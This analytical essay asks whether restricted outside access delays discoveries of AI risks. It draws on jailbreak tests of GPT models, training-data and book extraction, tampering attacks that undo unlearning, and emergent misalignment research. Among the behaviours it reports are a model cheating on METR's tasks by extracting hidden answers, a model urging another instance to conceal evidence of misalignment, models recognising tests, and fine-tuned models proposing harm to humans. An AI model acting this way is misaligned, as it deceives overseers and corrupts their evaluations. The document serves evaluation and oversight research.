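OpenAI's enforcement also takes persistence into account. Its automated systems escalate accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, and the consequences can range from extra monitoring to a ban. For hacking, the warning signs can include repeated attempts to chain exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws). A researcher who rewords one dangerous request 500 times will look a lot like a criminal doing the same. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" and offers verified security professionals a programme with looser restrictions. That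 programme is for defensive work such as finding and patching software flaws, so it doesn't obviously help someone trying to defeat OpenAI's own safeguards.

OpenAI can now make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that the company considers risky. An outside researcher whose early attempts raise suspicion may therefore be testing a version that is harder to jailbreak than the normal one. If the researcher fails, this doesn't show that the normal version is safe.

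Judging from incentives and arithmetic, delay is more likely for hard jailbreaks, but none of the dated findings above came from someone held up by a ban or a rate limit.

### GPT-5.5 and the repair nobody outside could check

GPT-5.5 is the best-documented case of limited access hindering a jailbreak test, though it affected the check on a repair, not the original discovery. The stakes were fairly high because OpenAI released the model to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses. AISI rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model it had tested on individual hacking tasks, and the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

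AISI tested those safeguards before the release. After six hours of expert work, it had a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. The jailbreak also worked over several turns when the model was acting as an agent.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. AISI was supposed to check the result, but the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that verification. Its own evidence came from separate campaigns in which external red teamers had found a number of serious hacking jailbreaks. According to OpenAI, the launch version blocked all the ones it had verified.

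Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) criticised this arrangement because the public had only OpenAI's word that the repaired safeguards worked. Hashim accepted that they might be robust and that monitoring and bans offered some extra protection. His criticism seems right given OpenAI's evidence, because blocking attacks that testers have already found is much easier than resisting new ones.

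Restricted access did not delay the first discovery, which came before release. It may have delayed the discovery of a weakness in the repaired version, if there was one. The immediate cause of any such delay was a technical fault, not a decision to keep AISI out. But such faults cause more disruption when access is by arrangement. A tester who depends on the developer for a special version has to wait for a new one if the first is faulty, and OpenAI did not postpone its launch to allow for that wait.

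AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, over several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards in response to the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round. This hints at what a proper check of the April repair might have found, but it doesn't prove that the repair had failed, because AISI was attacking a different model with different safeguards and had far better access. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a single round of repairs had been enough.

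### What a fast or slow discovery can prove

A quick jailbreak may reflect the number of flaws in a model more than how well outsiders can search for the dangerous ones, so it does not prove that access was adequate. Suppose a model has 100 separate flaws, and outsiders would take an average of 100 days to find any given one. They would find the first after about one day on average, because there are so many to find. The most dangerous flaw would still take an average of 100 days to find, and finding all 100 would take about 519 days.

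GPT-5.6 fits this pattern. AISI often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak, yet each new round of testing found more. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expected further red teaming to uncover similar ones.

A slow discovery is just as hard to interpret. The time AISI's experts needed to find a jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours, and they were attacking at the company's invitation both times. AISI believes the rise reflects stronger defences, which would be good news. If an ordinary researcher takes seven months to find the same jailbreak, the date alone doesn't show how much of that time is due to the defences, how much to lack of skill, and how much, if any, to fear of a ban.

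The testing of GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a comparison between levels of access. OpenAI's internal red team could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and it found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The four private firms had grey-box access, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI says that its team's privileged access gave it "a significant advantage" and made jailbreaks easier to find than they would have been from the model's external responses alone. This statement deserves some weight because OpenAI has good reason to defend its access rules.

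But the two groups differed in more than access. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The firms' jailbreaks counted only if they widened what the model would do without ruining its performance on a test of exploit-writing, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the jailbreaks it found itself met this standard. The firms may also have had less information than in July, when outside testers of GPT-5.6 could read the safety monitor's reasoning. The Astra card mentions only the feedback on blocking.

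AISI's results would have helped to resolve this, but the Astra card reports no jailbreak test by the institute. On 25 September, three weeks after the release, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Three days later, AISI published a study of Astra's behaviour in simulated attacks, so it did have some access to the model. But there is no AISI figure for the strength of Astra's safeguards to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

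OpenAI could settle much of the question with a fairly simple experiment. It could give two equally skilled teams the same model, safeguards and definition of success, but give one team ordinary accounts and the other grey-box access. It could then publish how long each team took to succeed. OpenAI already employs four firms that could do the work.

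## Was memorized training data found later because of the limits?

Memorized training data is much harder to recognise than a successful jailbreak, because language models invent a great deal of text and a copied passage can look just like an invented one. Telling them apart requires the original text, and most developers keep their training data secret. Memorization is therefore a good test of whether withholding information can delay a discovery even when anyone can query the model.

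Researchers knew about the problem well before ChatGPT. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) showed that queries alone could extract memorized text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Chatbots seemed safer because their developers had also trained them to hold conversations and to refuse some requests.

### An accidental discovery

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 11 July 2023, a researcher working on a different attack noticed that one unusual kind of prompt made it stop behaving like a chatbot and output unrelated text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of this text was copied word for word from the training data.

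The ten original authors spent about $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained real ones that the model had memorized. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, later put the number of passages at 27,171 for the same $200. Seven of the ten original authors worked at Google DeepMind, so most of these outsiders worked for a competitor.

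Dropbox, a file-storage company that uses OpenAI's models in its products, had already come across related behaviour in the spring, as Breitenbach and Wood (2024) describe in *Bye Bye Bye*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | Dropbox sees related outputs and takes them for hallucinations, or invented text |
| 11 July 2023 | Nasr and colleagues come across the flaw |
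| 31 July 2023 | They match some outputs to a public dataset and realise what they have found |
| Early August 2023 | Several other researchers find the same trick but don't recognise the training data |
| 30 August 2023 | The team reports the flaw to OpenAI |
| 28 November 2023 | The team publishes, after a customary 90-day wait |
| 24 January 2024 | Dropbox tells OpenAI that variants of the attack still work |
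| 29 January 2024 | OpenAI's filter blocks the variants |

If the version OpenAI launched already had the flaw, the team found it 223 days after launch and needed another 20 days to understand it. OpenAI changed the model after launch, so the flaw may have appeared later. The public learned about the flaw 120 days after the team understood it, but this wait did not delay its discovery.

The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* quotes the team's view that the attack "should've, would've, could've been found earlier" and reports their observation that nobody had noticed the weakness in more than a billion hours of use.

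### Queries, chat training and secret data

Limits on queries explain almost none of the delay in finding memorized training data. The team extracted it with a paid API account and $200, without seeing the model's internals.

The lack of access to the base model mattered more. A base model is the version before the developer trains it to converse, and it continues whatever text it receives. The standard memorization test relies on this behaviour. Researchers give the model short snippets and check whether it continues with training text. When Nasr and colleagues ran the test on gpt-3.5-turbo, they could identify only 0.02% of the output as part of a copied passage. On gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, the figure was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as high.

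They then took the 1,000 longest memorized passages that the chat model had already output and gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. The chat model completed the passage correctly 3.5% of the time, and the instruct model 75%. An auditor who ran the usual test on the chat model would have wrongly concluded that it had memorized very little. They think the original base model might not have been difficult to audit, but OpenAI never released it.

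Even with access to the base model, somebody would still have had to find a prompt that got past the chat training. Base model access would have shown that the text was stored in the model, but OpenAI could have replied that the chat training kept it from coming out.

Anyone who found such a prompt then had to recognise the training data in the replies. The attack made the model emit training data about 150 times as often as ordinary prompting did, but this was roughly 3% of the output. Much of the rest was nonsense, so someone glancing at a few replies could easily have missed the copied parts.

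Because OpenAI's training data were secret, the team built a substitute from nine terabytes of text in four public collections. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row (about 38 words) appeared verbatim in this substitute. To choose this length, they compared recent news articles with an older dataset. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. Indexing and searching for the whole study took three weeks on a single machine with 176 processor cores.

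Even this substitute dataset missed much of the memorized text. The team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 online, but only 70 of the 494 were in the dataset. With a 200-gigabyte dataset, the team would have found slightly less than a fifth of the memorized text it found with the full one.

GPT-2's history also suggests that verification was a serious obstacle. The 2020 team checked the model's outputs by hand and confirmed about 600 memorized examples. Nasr and colleagues prompted the same model in the same style, checked the results automatically, and found 165,628 distinct 50-token strings. The teams counted differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide. But after similar tests on models with public training data, Nasr's team concluded that the older attacks had worked far better than anyone had been able to confirm.

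The other sightings in 2023 fit this explanation. The researchers who found the trick in early August did not realise they were looking at training data, and neither did Nasr's team for the first 20 days. In terms of the formula for the expected wait, people made enough attempts and the flaw appeared often enough, but the chance of recognising it was very low.

The outputs Dropbox saw in April are weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that they contained any training data. Many open-weight models also drift into unrelated text after this kind of prompt, but they almost never produce memorized passages. The largest Llama model that Nasr and colleagues tested did so in less than 0.14% of cases, so dismissing such output as nonsense would usually have been correct.

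Secrecy doesn't fully explain why people failed to recognise the memorized text either. The team found its first match in The Pile, a public dataset it had used before, and anyone who suspected copying could have pasted a sentence into a search engine. Secret training data made checking slow and incomplete, but the people who saw the text in August may not have thought to check.

### What OpenAI's filter fixed

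Around the time of publication, OpenAI began blocking prompts like the team's. ChatGPT also started flagging them as violations of its terms and content policy, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words 'Forever' Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

A journalist at The Decoder tried the attack after the paper came out. It no longer drew any text from GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, but the version Microsoft sold through its Azure cloud still produced random passages. The journalist knew what to look for but, without a dataset to search, could not establish whether the passages were training data.

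In January 2024, Dropbox's engineers discovered that the filter covered only the simplest form of the attack. Using variants, they extracted more than 100 tokens of a software manual from GPT-3.5 and a passage of Genesis from GPT-4. Neither text is private, and a language model can be expected to know the Bible, but OpenAI confirmed both findings as training data extraction. It blocked the variants within five days of Dropbox's report. OpenAI had asked for 90 days before publication, but it allowed Breitenbach and Wood to publish earlier, on 19 March. The warning in ChatGPT evidently did not deter Dropbox, which worked through the API and had a commercial reason to check.

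Google released its Gemini models after the attack had become public. Nasr and colleagues still used it on Gemini 1.5 Pro to recover text from 23 training documents for $113.

A filter on prompts leaves the memorized text inside the model but removes a cheap way for outsiders to measure how much there is, so later findings may take longer. The team got around this with grey-box access, using the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning that OpenAI had offered customers since August 2023. A small amount of fine-tuning, costing about $3, undid much of the chat training and raised the share of output that belonged to memorized passages from 0.08% to 16.9%.

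Fine-tuning GPT-4 required limited research access, which OpenAI granted along with free credits. Fine-tuning raised the share from 0.60% to 11.35%. The team's original prompt attack had not worked on GPT-4, so how soon they could measure its memorization depended on OpenAI granting them access. At about the same time, Dropbox extracted isolated passages of GPT-4's memorized text with ordinary queries, but it could not estimate a rate.

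### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover entire books from four newer models. They tested the models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, through ordinary APIs that returned text but no word probabilities. They supplied only a short snippet from the start of each book, and the model had to produce the rest. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

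| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of main run | Jailbreak attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | 258 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | 5,179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | None needed |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the team chose different settings for each one. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. The team recovered nearly all of *1984* and two out-of-copyright novels from Claude, but most of its experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

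The developers had not said whether these books were in their training data, so the team again had to rule out coincidence. The team's score counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that circulates widely among people who train models. As a control, the team tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended, and none of the models could continue it.

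The scoring also guards against mistaking imitation for memorized text, the opposite of the mistake people made in 2023. Given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote pages with the right characters and much of the plot. A reader might well have taken them for the real book, but no passage matched the book closely enough to count as memorized.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April. The team found that they could extract books from them in August, about six and four months after release. Access had not improved since release, but by then the team had a list of promising books, mostly ones that a study published in May had shown an open-weight Llama model had memorized. Research on a model with few access limits had therefore helped them choose which books to test on more restricted models.

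Company limits narrowed the study. Claude and GPT-4.1 both required jailbreaks, which company rules generally forbid, and a single run on Claude often cost more than $100. The team gives cost as one reason for testing so few books.

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the team mentions no reply from xAI. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, though the team doesn't say that its report was the reason. On 9 December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

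### What open weights add

The May study, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), covered 200 books and 14 models. Because the researchers ran the models themselves, they could read the probability a model gave to each possible next token. They used these probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to output a passage, without needing it to actually do so.

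They took passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and multiplied the probabilities of the 50 that followed:

chance of an exact copy = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If a model gave every correct token a 90% probability, the result would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the result was at least 0.1%. They repeated the calculation starting at every tenth character of each book.

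Passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of copying exactly covered 43.26% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and passages with at least a 1% chance covered 90.89%. The team also got the model to write out nearly the whole book from its first few words. But the same model had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, so an audit based on averages would have made it look almost harmless.

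The method gave sensible results on books that the models could not have memorized. For one novel published in 2025, only the copyright notice and popular quotations were above the threshold, and all other passages were below it by many orders of magnitude.

Having the probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries needed. *The Great Gatsby* contains about 27,000 of these overlapping passages, and a researcher with the weights needs one calculation for each. Someone who could only sample outputs would need an average of 1,000 attempts to see a passage that the model produces 0.1% of the time, or 27 million attempts to do this for every passage in the book. Cooper and colleagues add that the model reproduces many such passages almost word for word on the first try if the researcher can control how it picks its words, which commercial APIs only partly allow.

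The probabilities are even more useful for showing that a model has not memorized something. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* scored below 0.4% on every open-weight model at every threshold the team reported, which is decent evidence that those models memorized little of it. The 4% for GPT-4.1 and *Harry Potter* is much harder to interpret, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text from GPT-4.1.

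This difference has had some importance in court. In 2025, two American courts held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, and both noted that the plaintiffs had not produced compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their work. An earlier extraction study might have given the judges a better picture of memorization in general, but it probably wouldn't have helped Kadrey, a plaintiff in one of the cases.

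Full access did not make discovery quick. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, ten months before the study came out. The gap between release and discovery was shorter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The first Llama models date from early 2023, and researchers knew that Meta had trained them on Books3. About a quarter of *Harry Potter* was covered by passages that the largest of these models had at least a 1% chance of reproducing exactly. Anyone who had obtained the weights could have measured this at any time in the two years before Cooper and colleagues did.

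### How much of the lag came from secrecy?

For ChatGPT, the only clean measurement of the delay is the 20 days Nasr's team took to recognise its own discovery. The researchers who saw the same thing in early August waited almost four months for the paper that explained it. If Dropbox's April outputs did include training data, Dropbox waited more than seven months. Secrecy about the training data probably caused a good part of these delays, but a lack of suspicion also contributed. Secrecy does not explain the months before anyone noticed the strange behaviour, when a routine test of the base model might have alerted researchers.

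Secrecy did very little to delay the discovery that models had memorized famous books, because the researchers already had the text. Most of the delay came from the time it took someone to develop a method and try it.

Secrecy matters far more for text that was never public. Companies also train models on licensed and proprietary documents, and a web search can't identify passages from those. Nasr and colleagues searched by hand for 494 ChatGPT outputs and did not find 344 of them online. Most of the 344 may well be invented, but only OpenAI can check whether some came from private documents. If they did, outsiders have had those passages since 2023.

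## Does deeper access reveal dangers that querying misses?

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have failed to bring it out. Someone who sees only the model's replies often can't tell which. Testers know when they have found a working jailbreak, but the results give them no sign of an ability they failed to bring out.

### How a test can miss a capability

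Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks. The tester writes 200 tasks, sends them through an ordinary account and counts the successes.

The model may refuse many of the tasks. Each refusal lowers the score, but the tester learns only about the model's safeguards, not its skill. Using a version without refusal training, often called a helpful-only model, removes most of this problem, though Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3-mini still refused some requests. Helpful-only models can also have flaws of their own. The same researchers, who work at OpenAI, found that the company's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject.

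The model may also try the tasks but do worse than it could. The cause is usually mundane, such as a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, but a model could also underperform on purpose. The raw text of its reasoning helps evaluators tell these cases apart. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically, and it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also finds reasoning text useful, but warns in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) that it may not remain so.

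A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. A model's reasoning text can reveal the problem if the model writes that it suspects a test.

Finally, the tester may draw too few samples. If a behaviour never appears in n independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/n. After 200 attempts without the behaviour, it could still occur about 1.5% of the time. Seeing the model's word probabilities can reduce the number of attempts needed, as it did in the study of memorized books.

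Deeper access lets outsiders fine-tune a model or read its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Fine-tuning can restore an ability that the developer trained the model not to show. Activations can reveal whether the model is keeping track of information that never appears in its output.

### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, January 2024) made the general argument that rigorous audits require more than querying a model. Until then, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on queries, and some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.

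Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a single bad answer can prove that a failure exists, but querying can't prove that none exists, because nobody can try every input. Looking inside the model can provide some evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the tester would have to compare many conversations and hope that they were representative.

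The paper reviews existing methods and doesn't measure how much more an auditor finds with each kind of access. A practising auditor of algorithms replied to it in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), arguing that an audit should establish whether a system harms people and leave engineers to find the cause. The auditor sees no need to invent inputs, because companies and regulators can supply records of how a system treated real people. The auditor also argues that a system's inner reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good range of discrimination tests.

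*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that query results reflect how the system behaves in practice, an advantage that modified models and internal measurements lack.

The auditor's reply works well for a hiring tool that has already scored thousands of applicants, but much less well for an unreleased language model, which has no records of real use and may never have produced its worst outcomes. It also assumes that a system which passes its tests will behave the same way afterwards. Apollo Research (2024), whose staff co-wrote the paper by Casper and colleagues, emphasised in its summary that testers should know whether a model does the right thing for the right reason. In March 2025, Apollo reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment tests as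 tests.

### An experiment with suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the two approaches directly. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and used eight "unlearning" methods to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model as each method ran and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

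They measured the knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. To check that a method hadn't simply broken the model, they combined its effect on this test with its effect on general ability:

unlearning score = (drop in hazardous knowledge − drop in general ability) / (original test score − score from guessing)

A perfect method would have an unlearning score of 1. The best method, representation rerouting, cut the test score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, which gave it an unlearning score of (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that almost all the hazardous knowledge was gone.

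The team then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six, called tampering attacks, changed the model's weights or activations. The table shows test scores for the original model and four of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
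| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tamper attack resistance held up best, but the model had trouble writing fluently afterwards. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. AISI also contributed attacks that most of the team couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65 models.

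The models probably had the biology knowledge before fine-tuning, even though some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, because it involved so little training. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights, and a single update raised the scores for six of the eight methods by more than 25 points.

The comparison also gave querying an advantage, because an outsider with an ordinary account could have run only two of the five input attacks directly. Two of the others use gradients, internal signals that show which changes to a prompt would help most, and the third uses word probabilities.

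The implications for a closed model are less clear. Customers can't change its weights, so if no prompt can bring the knowledge out, a query-only test correctly measured the risk customers pose. Che and colleagues respond that tampering helps predict which models are vulnerable to new input attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst cases from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest gain. They repeated the study with nine other models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than the input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

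All of these models derive from one small Llama model, and the size of the effect may depend on the test. In *TamperBench* (2026), a later benchmark of tampering attacks, increases in harmful behaviour on one safety test had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three others. Still, the experiment shows that a low score can greatly understate the knowledge in a model, even after several serious attempts to raise the score have failed. This matters most if someone might steal the weights, or if the developer plans to release them or sell fine-tuning.

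Full access doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention tampering attacks, although Meta was about to release the weights publicly.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had better access than a customer when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI supplied the final model, the raw reasoning and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards). It also provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent. METR doesn't list fine-tuning, word probabilities or activations among what it received, so this was still black-box access on the scale used by Charnock and colleagues.

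METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

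| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

None of these options is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such run as a failure could make the model look weaker than it is. Counting these runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the exploits also takes skill. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

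METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Deeper access therefore didn't make the main measurement robust, and some of the most useful evidence came from OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company that no customer could have seen, including attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would notice something worse.

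A future model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says this is "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm" because checking requires deep access to a company's internal systems. More weeks with the same API wouldn't help much. An assessor would need to know which incidents the developer had found, how its monitors worked, and whether it had trained the model in a way that could hide the evidence. METR's guidance for assessors, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, now covers internal incidents and that kind of training.

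METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. Both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Such terms are a problem for deeper access in general, because the developer can block more of a report when the assessor relies more on confidential evidence.

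### Emergent misalignment

The clearest case of an outside discovery that depended on changing a model began with an ordinary commercial product. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced on 20 August 2024 that every paying developer could fine-tune the model, at $25 per million training tokens. About six months later, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit, reported that a small amount of narrow training could make GPT-4o hostile in conversations unrelated to that training.

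The team found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own tendencies, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for simple code and received code with an undisclosed security flaw. At an assumed 300 tokens per example, one pass through the data would have cost about $45.

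When the researchers asked the new model to rate the security of its code, it answered 15 out of 100. They then asked it to rate its alignment with human values, and it answered 40, which made them suspicious enough to investigate. The model refused to give a napalm recipe, as a safe model would, but when they asked harmless questions about its wishes or about boredom, it sometimes proposed enslaving humanity or recommended dangerous activities. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set.

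Ordinary queries to GPT-4o could hardly have exposed this, because the unmodified model almost never answered that way. The flaw lay in how the model responded to further training. Training access also let the team run controls. Evans (2025), the founder of Truthful AI, explains in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that training on secure code produced no misalignment, and that training on insecure code produced essentially none if the user had asked for insecure code and given a reason.

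The team also trained a version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. This model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger could ask thousands of questions and see nothing wrong.

Outsiders could change GPT-4o through the API but not look inside it, while Wang and colleagues at OpenAI could do both. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing this feature made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that the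 model learns many characters from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters most likely to give such answers.

Outsiders needed open-weight models for this work. In June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London showed that bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even extreme-sports recommendations could produce the effect. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were more coherent than the original. Wang and colleagues note that the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and after a very small change to one part of the network. Other researchers could therefore study it cheaply and measure everything inside the models.

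Researchers have since made some progress in explaining the mechanism. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activations recorded before the narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the behaviour to attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Three of the five most influential heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model.

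### Finding more and finding sooner

Many serious findings have needed only queries. For example, Ahmed and colleagues extracted almost entire books through ordinary APIs. Even the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave its misaligned answers in reply to ordinary questions, although someone had to modify the model first.

Better questions can sometimes replace internal access. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before, which could have alerted them to a problem. Other tests of the model's behaviour also showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, which the main test had missed because its questions were about other things.

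The best evidence that internal access gives an earlier warning comes from the same paper. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on datasets with different shares of bad examples. The toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, but the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. By tracking this feature, a company adding data of uncertain quality could therefore detect a problem before it showed up in answers to any of its standard questions.

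This warning came at a smaller amount of bad data, but nobody has worked out how many days earlier that would be. The model trained on 5% bad data may also have been harmless, in which case the test was correct. The researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied badly misaligned models. When they searched without using the misalignment questions, the relevant features still ranked among the 100 that had increased most, but someone would then have had to recognise their significance.

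Che and colleagues found that tampering attacks needed less computation than the leading input attacks, so a tester with both kinds of access could get an answer sooner. Their experiment doesn't show how long outsiders without that access would have taken to find the same knowledge.

The dates for emergent misalignment are more useful here, because an outsider needs both the access and the idea to make a discovery.

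| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | OpenAI offers fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 20 August 2024 | OpenAI opens GPT-4o to fine-tuning |
| February 2025 | Betley and colleagues report emergent misalignment |
| 14 April 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 |
| 23 April 2025 | Evans reports a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 |

If OpenAI had allowed fine-tuning from the day it released GPT-4o, Betley and colleagues could have found the effect at most 99 days sooner, assuming the rest of their work took just as long. They might well have found it no sooner. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker form of the effect, and customers had been able to fine-tune it for about a year and a half. Some open-weight models showed the effect too, but nobody had thought to train a model on bad code and then ask about its wishes.

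Once researchers had the idea for the experiment, deeper access mattered a great deal. Evans had results for GPT-4.1 within nine days of its release, and the team couldn't have run the experiment on that model with queries alone.

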